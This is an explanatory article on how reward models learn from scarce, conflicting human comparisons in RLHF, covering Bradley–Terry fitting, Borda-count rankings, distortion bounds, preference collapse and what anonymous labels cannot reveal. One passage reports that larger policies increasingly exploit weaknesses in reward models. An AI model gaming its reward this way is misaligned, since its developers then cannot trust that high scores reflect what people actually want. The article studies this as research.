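# What simple reward models fail to capture when human preference data is scarce

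## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a single number to an AI system's output, meant to predict how much people would like it in context. Developers of language models (systems that produce text, such as chatbots) use reward models to score qualities that no program can check directly, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. They collect human judgments, fit the reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce text that scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

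Human judgments cost money, so a reward model has to generalize from a modest number of them to a vast range of outputs that nobody has judged. It tends to learn what most people want most of the time, and it easily misses preferences that hold only in some contexts or only for some people. The reasons depend on the details of the method, starting with the form of the judgments.

### From comparisons to scores

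Feedback usually takes the form of comparisons, in which a person called an annotator sees two outputs for the same prompt and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from the public dataset PRISM in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't record whether the correct name or the added caution was the reason.

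Nathan Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains that comparisons became the standard because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. A preference means only that the annotator judged one answer better than the other, and both may be wrong. Annotators often use a five- or eight-point scale to mark how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers commonly reduce this to "A" or "B" before training.

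To get from such labels to numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.4. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1.39 gives 80%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability. Comparisons can therefore determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a score of 2.4 means nothing by itself.

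Training runs the formula backwards. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ( score of the preferred answer − score of the other answer ).

If the annotator chose A in the example above, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. When people split 80 to 20 on the same pair, the average loss for that pair is lowest when the two scores differ by 1.39, a smaller gap than if everyone had agreed.

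The function r is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, the language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, according to Liu and colleagues' table), and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. Developers fit the weights by logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists. A difference between answers can't affect the score if the lists don't capture it. In practice, though, developers usually train the whole network, which can change what the lists capture.

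Training then adjusts the policy, the AI model that produces the outputs, to raise this score. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the policy's starting point limits its drift towards outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

One popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption that every answer has a place on one scale. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces this idea to two sources: the optimization methods come from control engineering, where a cost is something definite like the energy a machine uses, and the word "reward" comes from experiments on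 animal behaviour. Human preferences, by contrast, drift over time, and nobody can write down their optimum. In his 2026 lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert lists what the single number has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface on the screen.

### Where reward models stand in 2026

RLHF is now used alongside other sources of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. With rubrics, a language model judges the output on each of a set of written criteria, and the judgments are combined into one number. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend training to open-ended tasks, but one that depends strongly on the judge. In AI feedback, a language model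 replaces the human annotator.

Developers mostly use automatic checks where answers can be verified, but the most detailed public accounts show that they still use human comparisons for conversation. In October 2026, NVIDIA described two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). It trained the larger one with both verifiable rewards and RLHF, and the smaller one with verifiable rewards alone. For an earlier and bigger model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained a separate chat specialist through several rounds of RLHF, then transferred its skills and those of other specialists to the main model. The Chinese company StepFun also divides its reward system, described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), into one part for verifiable tasks and another for everything else.

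Many reward models are now generative, meaning that a language model reasons in text about two answers before it outputs a judgment. NVIDIA adopted this design in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), citing several studies in which generative reward models generalized better than plain Bradley–Terry ones. StepFun still trains its generative reward model on pairwise preferences, with a loss much like the one above, and converts the output into a Bradley–Terry win rate. The training data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still include human judgments, from the human-annotated preference dataset HelpSteer3 and from part of a collection of 140,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.

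NVIDIA also reports that larger policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller or less capable. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA responded by enlarging both the reward model and its training data. This evidence comes from one company's training runs, and because both increased together, we can't tell which mattered.

Some projects do without human comparisons. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), about a model that predicts how software environments respond to an agent's actions, combines an AI judge's rubric score with a rule-based check in a ratio of nine to one. But written criteria can still depend on comparisons. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), both the model that writes the criteria and the model that applies them learn by predicting preference labels,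 so the criteria may miss whatever the labels miss. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules with two kinds of learned reward model and adds human-written answers to guide style.

Much less is public about the closed models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the training material for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data for Claude Opus 5 but does not specify whether the preferences came from people or AI systems. Neither company gives amounts. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, so it is hard to support a claim either that human comparisons have become marginal or that they still dominate.

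### Three kinds of scarcity

"Scarce data" can mean that there are few comparisons in total. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. About 50,000 came from two human-annotated datasets, and NVIDIA generated part of the rest synthetically, for instance by inducing a strong model to give bad answers. Price is one reason such datasets are small. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000, and expects the buyer to discard much of the early batches.

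Scarcity can also mean few comparisons per annotator, which matters when the goal is to learn how people differ. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, according to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). That is about 46 pairs per annotator. Annotators judged more than 46 each on average, because several people judged each pair, but this is still little data for learning one person's preferences across medicine, poetry and computer code.

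Scarcity can also mean few comparisons per context. In a set of 82,000 pairs, a type of question that accounts for one in ten thousand appears about eight times. If 80% of people would agree on the better answer to such a question, a single label is wrong 20% of the time, and the majority of five independent labels is wrong about 6% of the time.

Preference data can be scarce overall, for a particular person, or for a particular topic, and fixing one shortage may not fix the others. Collecting one comparison from each of fifty thousand new people would greatly enlarge the dataset but reveal almost nothing about any individual. If they all asked about cooking, their comparisons would not help with medicine either.

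### How an exception gets lost

Several different faults can make a reward model apply a general rule where people wanted an exception, so scarce data alone does not explain why the model missed a particular exception. A fix for one fault may not work for another.

A reward model's capacity is the range of functions it can express, which depends on its size, inputs and form. For example, the users of a writing assistant might like an informal tone, except in letters of condolence. If the reward model has only one adjustable weight, on informality, that weight will be positive because users usually prefer informality, and the model will score an informal letter of condolence above a formal one. Even a million more comparisons would not change this, but the model could learn the exception if it had a second weight that applied only to letters of condolence.

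A reward model with that additional weight may still fail because of regularization, which is anything in training that favours simpler or smaller solutions, such as a penalty on large weights or stopping early. Suppose the first weight gives informal letters a lead of 1, and only 20 of 10,000 comparisons concern condolences, all won by the formal letter. A second weight of −2 would reverse the lead for condolences and lower the average loss by 0.002. But if the penalty is 0.001 times the square of that weight, it adds 0.004, which is more than the reduction in loss. Training instead settles on a second weight of about −0.6, which leaves informal condolence letters ahead by 0.4.

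Both failures are cases of underfitting, in which the reward model has not learned a pattern that is present in the training labels. Developers can often detect underfitting by checking the model on its training comparisons, because it gets the exceptional ones wrong even there. With a looser penalty, however, a model trained on only 20 labels may also learn coincidences, such as giving higher scores to letters with an opening phrase that happened to appear in the winning ones. Developers regularize to prevent this, and they are most tempted to do so when they have little data.

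Misspecification is a separate problem in which the model's form cannot express the true preferences, however much data there is. Strictly speaking, a model that is too small is also misspecified, but the term is more useful when kept for faults that a larger model would not fix. For example, annotators might choose the shorter of two answers unless the longer one is much more accurate. Given a short, a medium and a long answer, each slightly more accurate than the one before, they prefer the short answer to the medium one and the medium answer to the long one. But they prefer the long answer to the short one, because the two slight differences in accuracy add up to a large one. A model that gives each answer a single score cannot reproduce this cycle, even if it is an enormous neural network. If its scores follow the preference for shorter answers, they cannot also capture the exception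 for accuracy. A model that examines both answers together could get all three comparisons right.

Some properties of people's preferences are non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the kind collected would not determine them. Suppose 1,000 people each make one anonymous choice between a plain reply and a formal one, and 700 choose the plain reply. Everyone might choose the plain reply 70% of the time, or 300 people might always want the formal one, a minority preference that a developer might want to respect. The labels look identical in both cases, so a larger model or another million anonymous choices could not distinguish them. The developer could distinguish them by asking the same people again and recording who gave each answer.

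### A running example: the health chatbot

The calculations and comparisons below use an invented example. A company runs a health chatbot and asks people to choose between a brief answer and a detailed answer to the same question. People choose the brief answer 80% of the time on ordinary questions, but the detailed one 80% of the time on questions about the dose of a medicine. Dose questions make up 10% of the data.

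Of 10,000 comparisons, 9,000 concern ordinary questions, and people chose the brief answer in 7,200 of these and the detailed one in 1,800. The other 1,000 concern doses, and people chose the detailed answer in 800 of these and the brief one in 200. A reward model that matched both patterns would score the brief answer 1.39 higher than the detailed one on ordinary questions and 1.39 lower on dose questions.

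Taken together, the users have a preference that reverses with the context. The percentages do not show who makes up the dissenting 20% in each group. The dissent could come from careless clicks spread across all users, or from a minority who always want detail and others who never do.

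## Theory: what a single score keeps when people disagree

Suppose a developer had unlimited comparisons and a reward model large enough to give any output any score. If the model still failed to capture a preference, the cause would be that each output gets only one score, not scarce data, underfitting or regularization. The health chatbot's reward model would keep the exception for medicine doses, because its input includes the question. But its input doesn't include who is asking, so the model would have to merge the 80% and the 20% into a single pair of scores.

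### Ranking outputs by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but never reaches the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that with hidden context, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks outputs by Borda count, which is an output's average chance of beating another output:

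Borda(A) = average of P(A preferred to B) over all outputs B.

One output gets a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. This theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and no restriction on the scores. The Borda count is named after an old voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it.

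The proof starts from the fact that training ends when no small change to any score would lower the loss. At that point, the model's predicted average win rate for each output equals that output's actual average win rate. Raising an output's score always raises its predicted win rate, so an output that actually wins more often must end up with a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equality back through Bradley and Terry to Zermelo. The early versions assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the newer result holds even when they don't.

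Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so information about the grant loses most comparisons and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Leaving it out spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of advice they need to afford college.

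A Borda count gives every win the same weight, however strongly the person prefers the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda count equals its average percentile, which is its position in each person's own ranking of the outputs, averaged over people. How much someone prefers one output to another therefore affects the score only through the number of other outputs they rank between the two.

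| Share of people | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.94 |

If everyone picks the option they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted model scores A 0.41 higher than B. But B is worth far more on average, because the majority values B almost as much as A, while the minority gets nothing from A.

Less reliable annotators would help here, because choices carry some information about how much people care only when they are not perfectly consistent. Suppose each person instead chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap between their two values multiplied by a number β that measures how reliably they follow their preferences. At moderate values of β, the minority chooses B almost every time, while the majority, whose two values differ by only 0.1, chooses nearly at random, so B wins overall. The fit puts A first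 only once β passes about 16, when the majority picks A five times in six.

The fitted ranking matches average utility when people's deviations from the average follow the same random pattern for every output, as ordinary carelessness might. It can go wrong when the deviations are specific to particular outputs, as they are with the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it can be wrong even when, in every pair, most people favour the output with the higher average utility. They also criticise average utility itself, since it gives the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. They propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of scores instead of one.

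### What the average win rate favours

According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda count favours outputs that many people find acceptable over outputs that some people love and others dislike. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short one at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium one at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But if readers choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it gets the highest score even though no type of reader values it above 1.

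The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of user disagree about which of two answers is better, and neither type puts a third answer first. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. To see whether this could happen with real opinions, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much each political group valued each possible answer. For 306 of the questions, some change in how often the answers appeared would have altered the Borda ranking. They inferred the groups' values from a statistical model of the survey responses, so the result shows that the problem can arise without contrived preferences, but it doesn't measure how often real reward models have it.

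Language models make the sampling problem worse because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies of one answer can substantially change the scores of the others. They also describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone has to choose how to measure similarity.

Developers can also discard disagreement before training starts, by having several people judge each pair and keeping only the majority's verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted scores then follow a different voting rule, called Copeland, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. For the health chatbot, this would turn an 80–20 split into a unanimous one.

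### The closest Bradley–Terry distribution

Borda count determines the order of the scores, but a reward model also predicts probabilities, which can be wrong even when the order is right. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give an exact condition for when scores can reproduce a set of comparisons. There must be a way to assign each output a positive number so that the odds of one output beating another equal the ratio of their numbers. For example, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1.

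A group's pooled choices can break this rule even when each member's choices follow it. Suppose half of the annotators choose A over B at odds of 9 to 1 and B over C at 9 to 1, and therefore A over C at 81 to 1. The other half have no preference and choose at random. In the pooled data, A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Scores that fit those two figures would imply that A beats C 84% of the time, but A actually beats C 74% of the time.

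Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit then converges to the closest Bradley–Terry distribution. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities stands in for another, and they weight each pair by how often annotators compared it. If annotators compare the three pairs above equally often, the fit looks like this:

| Pair | True win rate | Fitted win rate |
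|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | 66% |
| B against C | 70% | 66% |
| A against C | 74% | 79% |

A's average win rate is 72% in both columns, as the Borda theorem requires. But all three predictions are wrong, and more data would not correct them. In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues trained models on up to 131,072 comparisons from preferences that no scores could represent. The learned scores kept getting closer to the predicted target, but the average error in the win rates was still 6.6 percentage points at the end. When scores could represent the preferences, the error fell to 2.8 points.

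The condition always holds if the winning and losing outputs come from independent sources, such as one system that writes good answers and another that writes bad ones. It may fail if someone makes the winning answer by editing the losing one. Even when the condition holds, the scores may not mean anything useful. With two independent sources, an output's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source is to produce it than the bad source, so the score reflects human preferences only as well as the sources do.

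When data is limited, how quickly a model learns the right order of outputs depends on the margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap between two outputs' true scores, and when it is small, the model can easily get their order backwards. Connectivity measures how well the collected comparisons determine the score differences that matter where the model will be used. It is low when few comparisons link those outputs, directly or indirectly. Disagreement narrows the margin, so the model needs more comparisons to learn the order.

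Pukdee and colleagues checked both quantities by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and testing them all on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82%. The SHP dataset had the smallest margins but the best connectivity to the test set, and it gave 78% accuracy, against 74% and 75% for two datasets that emphasize safety. Accuracy didn't always rise with connectivity, since the safety dataset with about a quarter of the other's connectivity did slightly better.

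The results so far assume that the model can assign any score to any output. Under that assumption, an output that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the simplest reward models. The same weights apply to every comparison, so the weights that fit best overall can reverse a preference that all annotators share. A model may therefore fail to reflect a preference because it has too little capacity, even when all annotators agree.

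### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with reliability β, as in the two-option case. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that no average utility is lost.

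No method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

if each person supplies one comparison, even with unlimited people. For large β this is roughly β/2. At β = 5, someone who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and the formula gives 2.53.

To see where that number comes from, suppose 2.5% of people value one special output at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 97.5% value the special output at 0 and all others at 0.01. With β = 5, every output wins half of its comparisons against every other, so nobody can tell from the labels which one is special. Yet the special output is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any alternative. The minority's preference is a hundred times as strong as the majority's, but because the logistic curve flattens out, it moves the choice probability only about forty times as far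 from one half.

Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF does worse than this minimum. If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is between about β and order β². Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum exactly. Instead of using a single score, this method searches for a policy whose outputs win at least half of the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. It can therefore also handle cyclic preferences, which no set of scores can represent.

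The gap widens when the policy has to stay close to its starting point, as it does in practice. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and can be unlimited if the two outputs in a pair are not drawn independently. Nash learning keeps its guarantee. Their proof uses three outputs, A, B and C. In a numerical version with β = 10, nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 3 people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost all comparisons involve C, so the scores of A and B depend on how often each beats C. Both nearly always lose, but B's few supporters give it slightly more wins than A gets. The starting policy almost never produces C, and the requirement to stay close to that policy keeps C rare. Training therefore favors B over A, even though B's average value is less than a three-hundredth of A's.

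In this case the single score harms the majority. Pooling can harm either the majority or a minority, depending on which comparisons the developer collected. These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and they don't show how much a typical population loses. In the two-option case at the start, the ratio is 0.94 to 0.6, or about 1.6.

Nash learning's guarantee covers only the average over the whole population, so a subgroup can still do badly. A follow-up paper, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), extends the same bound to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. Its policy can respond differently to different users, so it requires each user's group memberships both in training and in use. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest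 group. If the members of a group share a favourite output and the policy is allowed to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, which was better than Nash learning because Nash learning, a population-wide method, made several subgroups worse off. The researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at some of the data, so the method's improvement may be smaller for groups picked in advance. Still, the improvement came from information that is unavailable to a reward model trained on anonymous labels.

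### From a narrow majority to a uniform policy

Policy training can remove a minority preference that the reward model has captured perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two responses that people prefer 51% and 49% of the time. An accurate reward model scores the first one 0.04 higher, but a policy that only maximizes reward gives that response every time.

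The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy softens this. Let λ be the strength of the penalty. After training, the odds between the two responses are

starting odds × (51/49)^(1/λ).

If the starting policy is evenly split, λ = 1 gives the first response 51% of the time, which matches people's preferences. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.1 raises this to 60%, and λ = 0.01 raises it to 98%. If the starting policy already gives the first response 90% of the time, it will continue to do so even with λ = 1, although people are almost evenly divided. If it practically never gives one of the responses, training can't restore that response. Xiao and colleagues call the resulting disregard for minority preferences "preference collapse".

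They found that two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, often start out close to this extreme. Given two of its own responses to a prompt, the starting model usually assigned nearly all of the probability to one of them. This is limited evidence, because Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length may be the cause, and longer texts have much lower probabilities. A model can also assign one wording a far lower probability than another while still giving substantial probability to the opinion it expresses.

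Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives a response. This term's average is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are. The best policy then produces responses in exactly the proportions that the reward model implies, 51 to 49 in the example. The method made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish when applied to all possible text, so the researchers restricted it to responses to which the starting model gives a reasonably high probability and kept the old penalty for the rest. By their measure, this version reduced the mismatch between policy and reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. The Llama figure comes from the most favourable of three settings, and the best reduction in the least favourable one was about 13%.

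Matching proportions makes sense for questions of taste, but not for questions with one correct answer, which Xiao and colleagues exclude. It also doesn't ensure that people in the minority get the answers they prefer. If the health chatbot gave detailed answers to a random 20% of ordinary questions, people who want detail would still get brief answers 80% of the time, and some people who want brevity would get detail.

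### The case for averaging

Shirali and colleagues accept that a policy which can't tell its users apart has to combine their preferences somehow, and that every way of doing so disappoints someone. They ask which combination makes sense. They divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and prove that under mild conditions only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a well-defined goal. Adding 100 to all of one type's rewards changes nothing that anyone could observe. It also leaves the ranking of outputs under a weighted sum unchanged, but it can change the ranking under a rule such as "maximize the reward of the worst-off type", because it may alter which type counts as worst off. Among weighted sums, the average over users is the natural choice unless there is a reason to count some people more than others.

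The argument assumes that comparisons are the only data. It shows that comparisons alone don't define the goal of helping the worst-off, not that the goal is bad. Shirali and colleagues say that the choice of goal is a social question as well as a technical one. Their result also undercuts the developer's reply, because standard training follows the Borda count rather than the average reward, and no method can learn the average reward from anonymous labels.

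The pooled win rate of an output depends on both the average gap in reward and how much that gap varies between people. If the developer records which labels came from the same person, a model can estimate this variation and partly correct for it. The correction is approximate, but it needs only two labels per person.

If every type of user labels every pair, an exact method can recover the average reward from the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all types choose A rather than all choosing B are the product of each type's odds. The log of that product is the sum of the types' reward gaps between A and B, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average gap. Shirali and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of user, who wanted long, short or medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the true average reward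 on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with ordinary training on anonymous labels. For a policy trained directly on the comparisons, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

But the method discards every pair on which the types disagree, which is a serious waste when labels are scarce. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must do the same. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores. This uses all the labels, but the developer has to know each annotator's type and have enough comparisons from every type to train its model.

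## Theory: which distinctions comparison labels cannot reveal

A developer could drop the single score, as Nash learning does, and still misread people's preferences, because some distinctions can't be identified from anonymous comparison labels. Each label records which of two outputs somebody clicked. It doesn't record whether that person would click the same one tomorrow, how much they cared, or whether they noticed the difference that mattered.

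### Three readings of a split vote

Suppose half of the annotators choose answer A and half choose B. Everyone might be choosing at random. Half might firmly want A and half firmly want B. Or perhaps nobody has a preference, and people click an answer only because the form requires one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate these cases. They describe each question with three quantities:

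- μ, the average direction of preference, runs from −1 (everyone always prefers B) to 1 (everyone always prefers A). A response without a preference counts as 0.
- τ, persistent disagreement, is the variance across people of each person's own average direction. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendencies, however erratic, and 1 if two equal camps never waver.
- α is the share of responses with no strict preference, whether because of a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare the answers.

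If people without a preference split their clicks evenly, the share of votes for A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so the votes limit them only loosely: α can be anything up to 1 − |μ|, and τ anything up to 1 − α − μ². Three very different populations therefore produce the same 50–50 vote:

| Population | μ | τ | α | Changes answer when asked again | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
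| Everyone chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

On the health chatbot's ordinary questions, 80% of choices went to the brief answer, so μ = 0.6. The other 20% could come from careless clicks spread across all users (τ = 0) or from a firm minority who want the detailed answer (τ = 0.64). It could also be that 60% of users always want the brief answer and the other 40% have no preference (τ = 0.24, α = 0.4). Then nobody wants the detailed answer, and all the choices for it come from users with no preference who had to pick one.

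When people's votes disagree, a developer would want to average them if the cause is noise, personalize if people are in firm camps, and ask a better question if people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer can't use anonymous votes to choose among these responses. If two populations produce the same votes, any procedure that uses the votes to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

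### Asking again, and letting people abstain

To measure persistent disagreement, a developer can ask the same person the same question twice. Let D_diff be how often two different annotators disagree, and D_same how often one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer. Then

τ = 2 × (D_diff − D_same).

If different annotators disagree 48% of the time and the same annotator changes their answer 18% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.18) = 0.60. The formula works because two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, while two answers from an annotator whose average direction is m disagree with probability (1 − m²)/2. Averaging the second expression over annotators and subtracting it from the first gives half the variance of m, and τ is that variance. The 48% corresponds to a 60–40 vote, which on its own is compatible with any τ from 0 to 0.96.

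Repeating a question can't show whether a person lacks a preference, because their clicks look equally random whether they had a fleeting preference each time or none at all. If 40% of the health chatbot's users are indifferent, repeats would correctly give τ = 0.24, but α could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The share of people who use an option to abstain measures α directly but doesn't determine τ. A developer needs both repeats and an option to abstain to determine all three quantities, and needs separate buttons to distinguish ties from answers that people find impossible to compare.

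These quantities are specific to each question, so measuring them takes many labels per question. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous labels for each question, plus between 2 and 64 repeated pairs and the same number of labels with an abstain option. Only the combination reliably picked the right treatment. For one question with the margins in the simulation and a 5% risk of error, their mathematical guarantee requires about 36,000 anonymous labels, 9,000 repeated pairs and 570 labels with an abstain option.

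Such guarantees are conservative, but preference datasets usually have only a handful of labels per question. A developer with so few labels could still apply the formula to the whole dataset, because the average τ over many questions is twice the gap between the two average disagreement rates. This requires only two annotators and one repeat per question, though it won't show which questions divide people.

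Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data generated from their own model, which checks the algebra but not the assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that repeated answers are independent. Suppose all annotators choose at random, but half of them remember their earlier answer and repeat it. D_same falls from 50% to 25%, and the formula gives τ = 0.5 when the truth is 0. The model also assumes that people's tendencies are stable. If people are in two camps with firm, opposite preferences and a tenth of them change sides between sittings, τ comes out as 0.8 instead of 1. Waiting longer before asking again reduces the memory problem but gives people more time to change their minds.

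The assumption that indifferent people split their clicks evenly could also easily fail. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and three quarters of them click whichever answer comes first, while everyone else divides evenly. The first answer gets 60% of the votes, although people don't prefer it on average. A developer who doesn't know about this habit can't recover even μ from the votes.

Even an accurate τ wouldn't explain why people differ. Two annotators may have different values, or they may have read the instructions differently and stuck to their readings.

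### How many repeats it takes to learn average utility

Repeated questions can also help a developer learn average utility, which can't be determined from one comparison per user, however many users take part. Suppose people again choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with reliability β = 5. For 10% of them, A is worth one unit more than B, and they choose A 99.3% of the time. The other 90% find B better by 0.044 and choose it 55.5% of the time. A wins exactly half of the comparisons, although its average utility is 0.06 higher. If the two outputs' names are swapped, A still wins half of the comparisons, but B has the higher average utility.

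Asking each person for three comparisons can distinguish the two populations, but asking for two cannot. A wins both of two comparisons for 27.7% of people in either population, whereas it wins all three for 17.7% of people in the population where it is better and 15.4% in the other.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves a general version of this. If each person compares the same pair d times, the labels reveal only the first d moments of the win probability, which are the population averages of its powers from 1 to d. For any d, two populations can share all of these moments and still disagree about which output is better. The number of repeats needed grows as the outputs get closer in average utility, in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap that matters.

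The most obvious method needs many more repeats than that. It estimates each person's utility gap and then averages the estimates. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, the method cuts off any estimated gap above 1. For people whose true gap is 1, the errors can then go only downwards, and removing this bias takes on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. Aiyer and Shao fix the problem with a different estimate of each person's gap:

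(H_w − H_(d−w)) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0.

Here w is the number of times the person chose A. The bias of this estimate shrinks exponentially with d, so on the order of log(1/Δ) repeats are enough, which matches the lower bound.

The number of repeats needed also depends strongly on β, which the logarithm doesn't show. According to the error bound in the proof, 12 repeats are enough for a gap of 0.1 if β = 1, but the same guarantee takes about 380 if β = 5. Fewer may be enough in practice, but it makes sense that a larger β requires more, because someone who chooses A every time gives little indication of how much better they think it is.

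Most people don't have to answer that often, though. A randomized version of the method draws a number of repeats for each person, usually small, and gives extra weight to the rare long runs. In simulations with gaps from 0.06 down to 0.002, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person. The number of people still has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/Δ².

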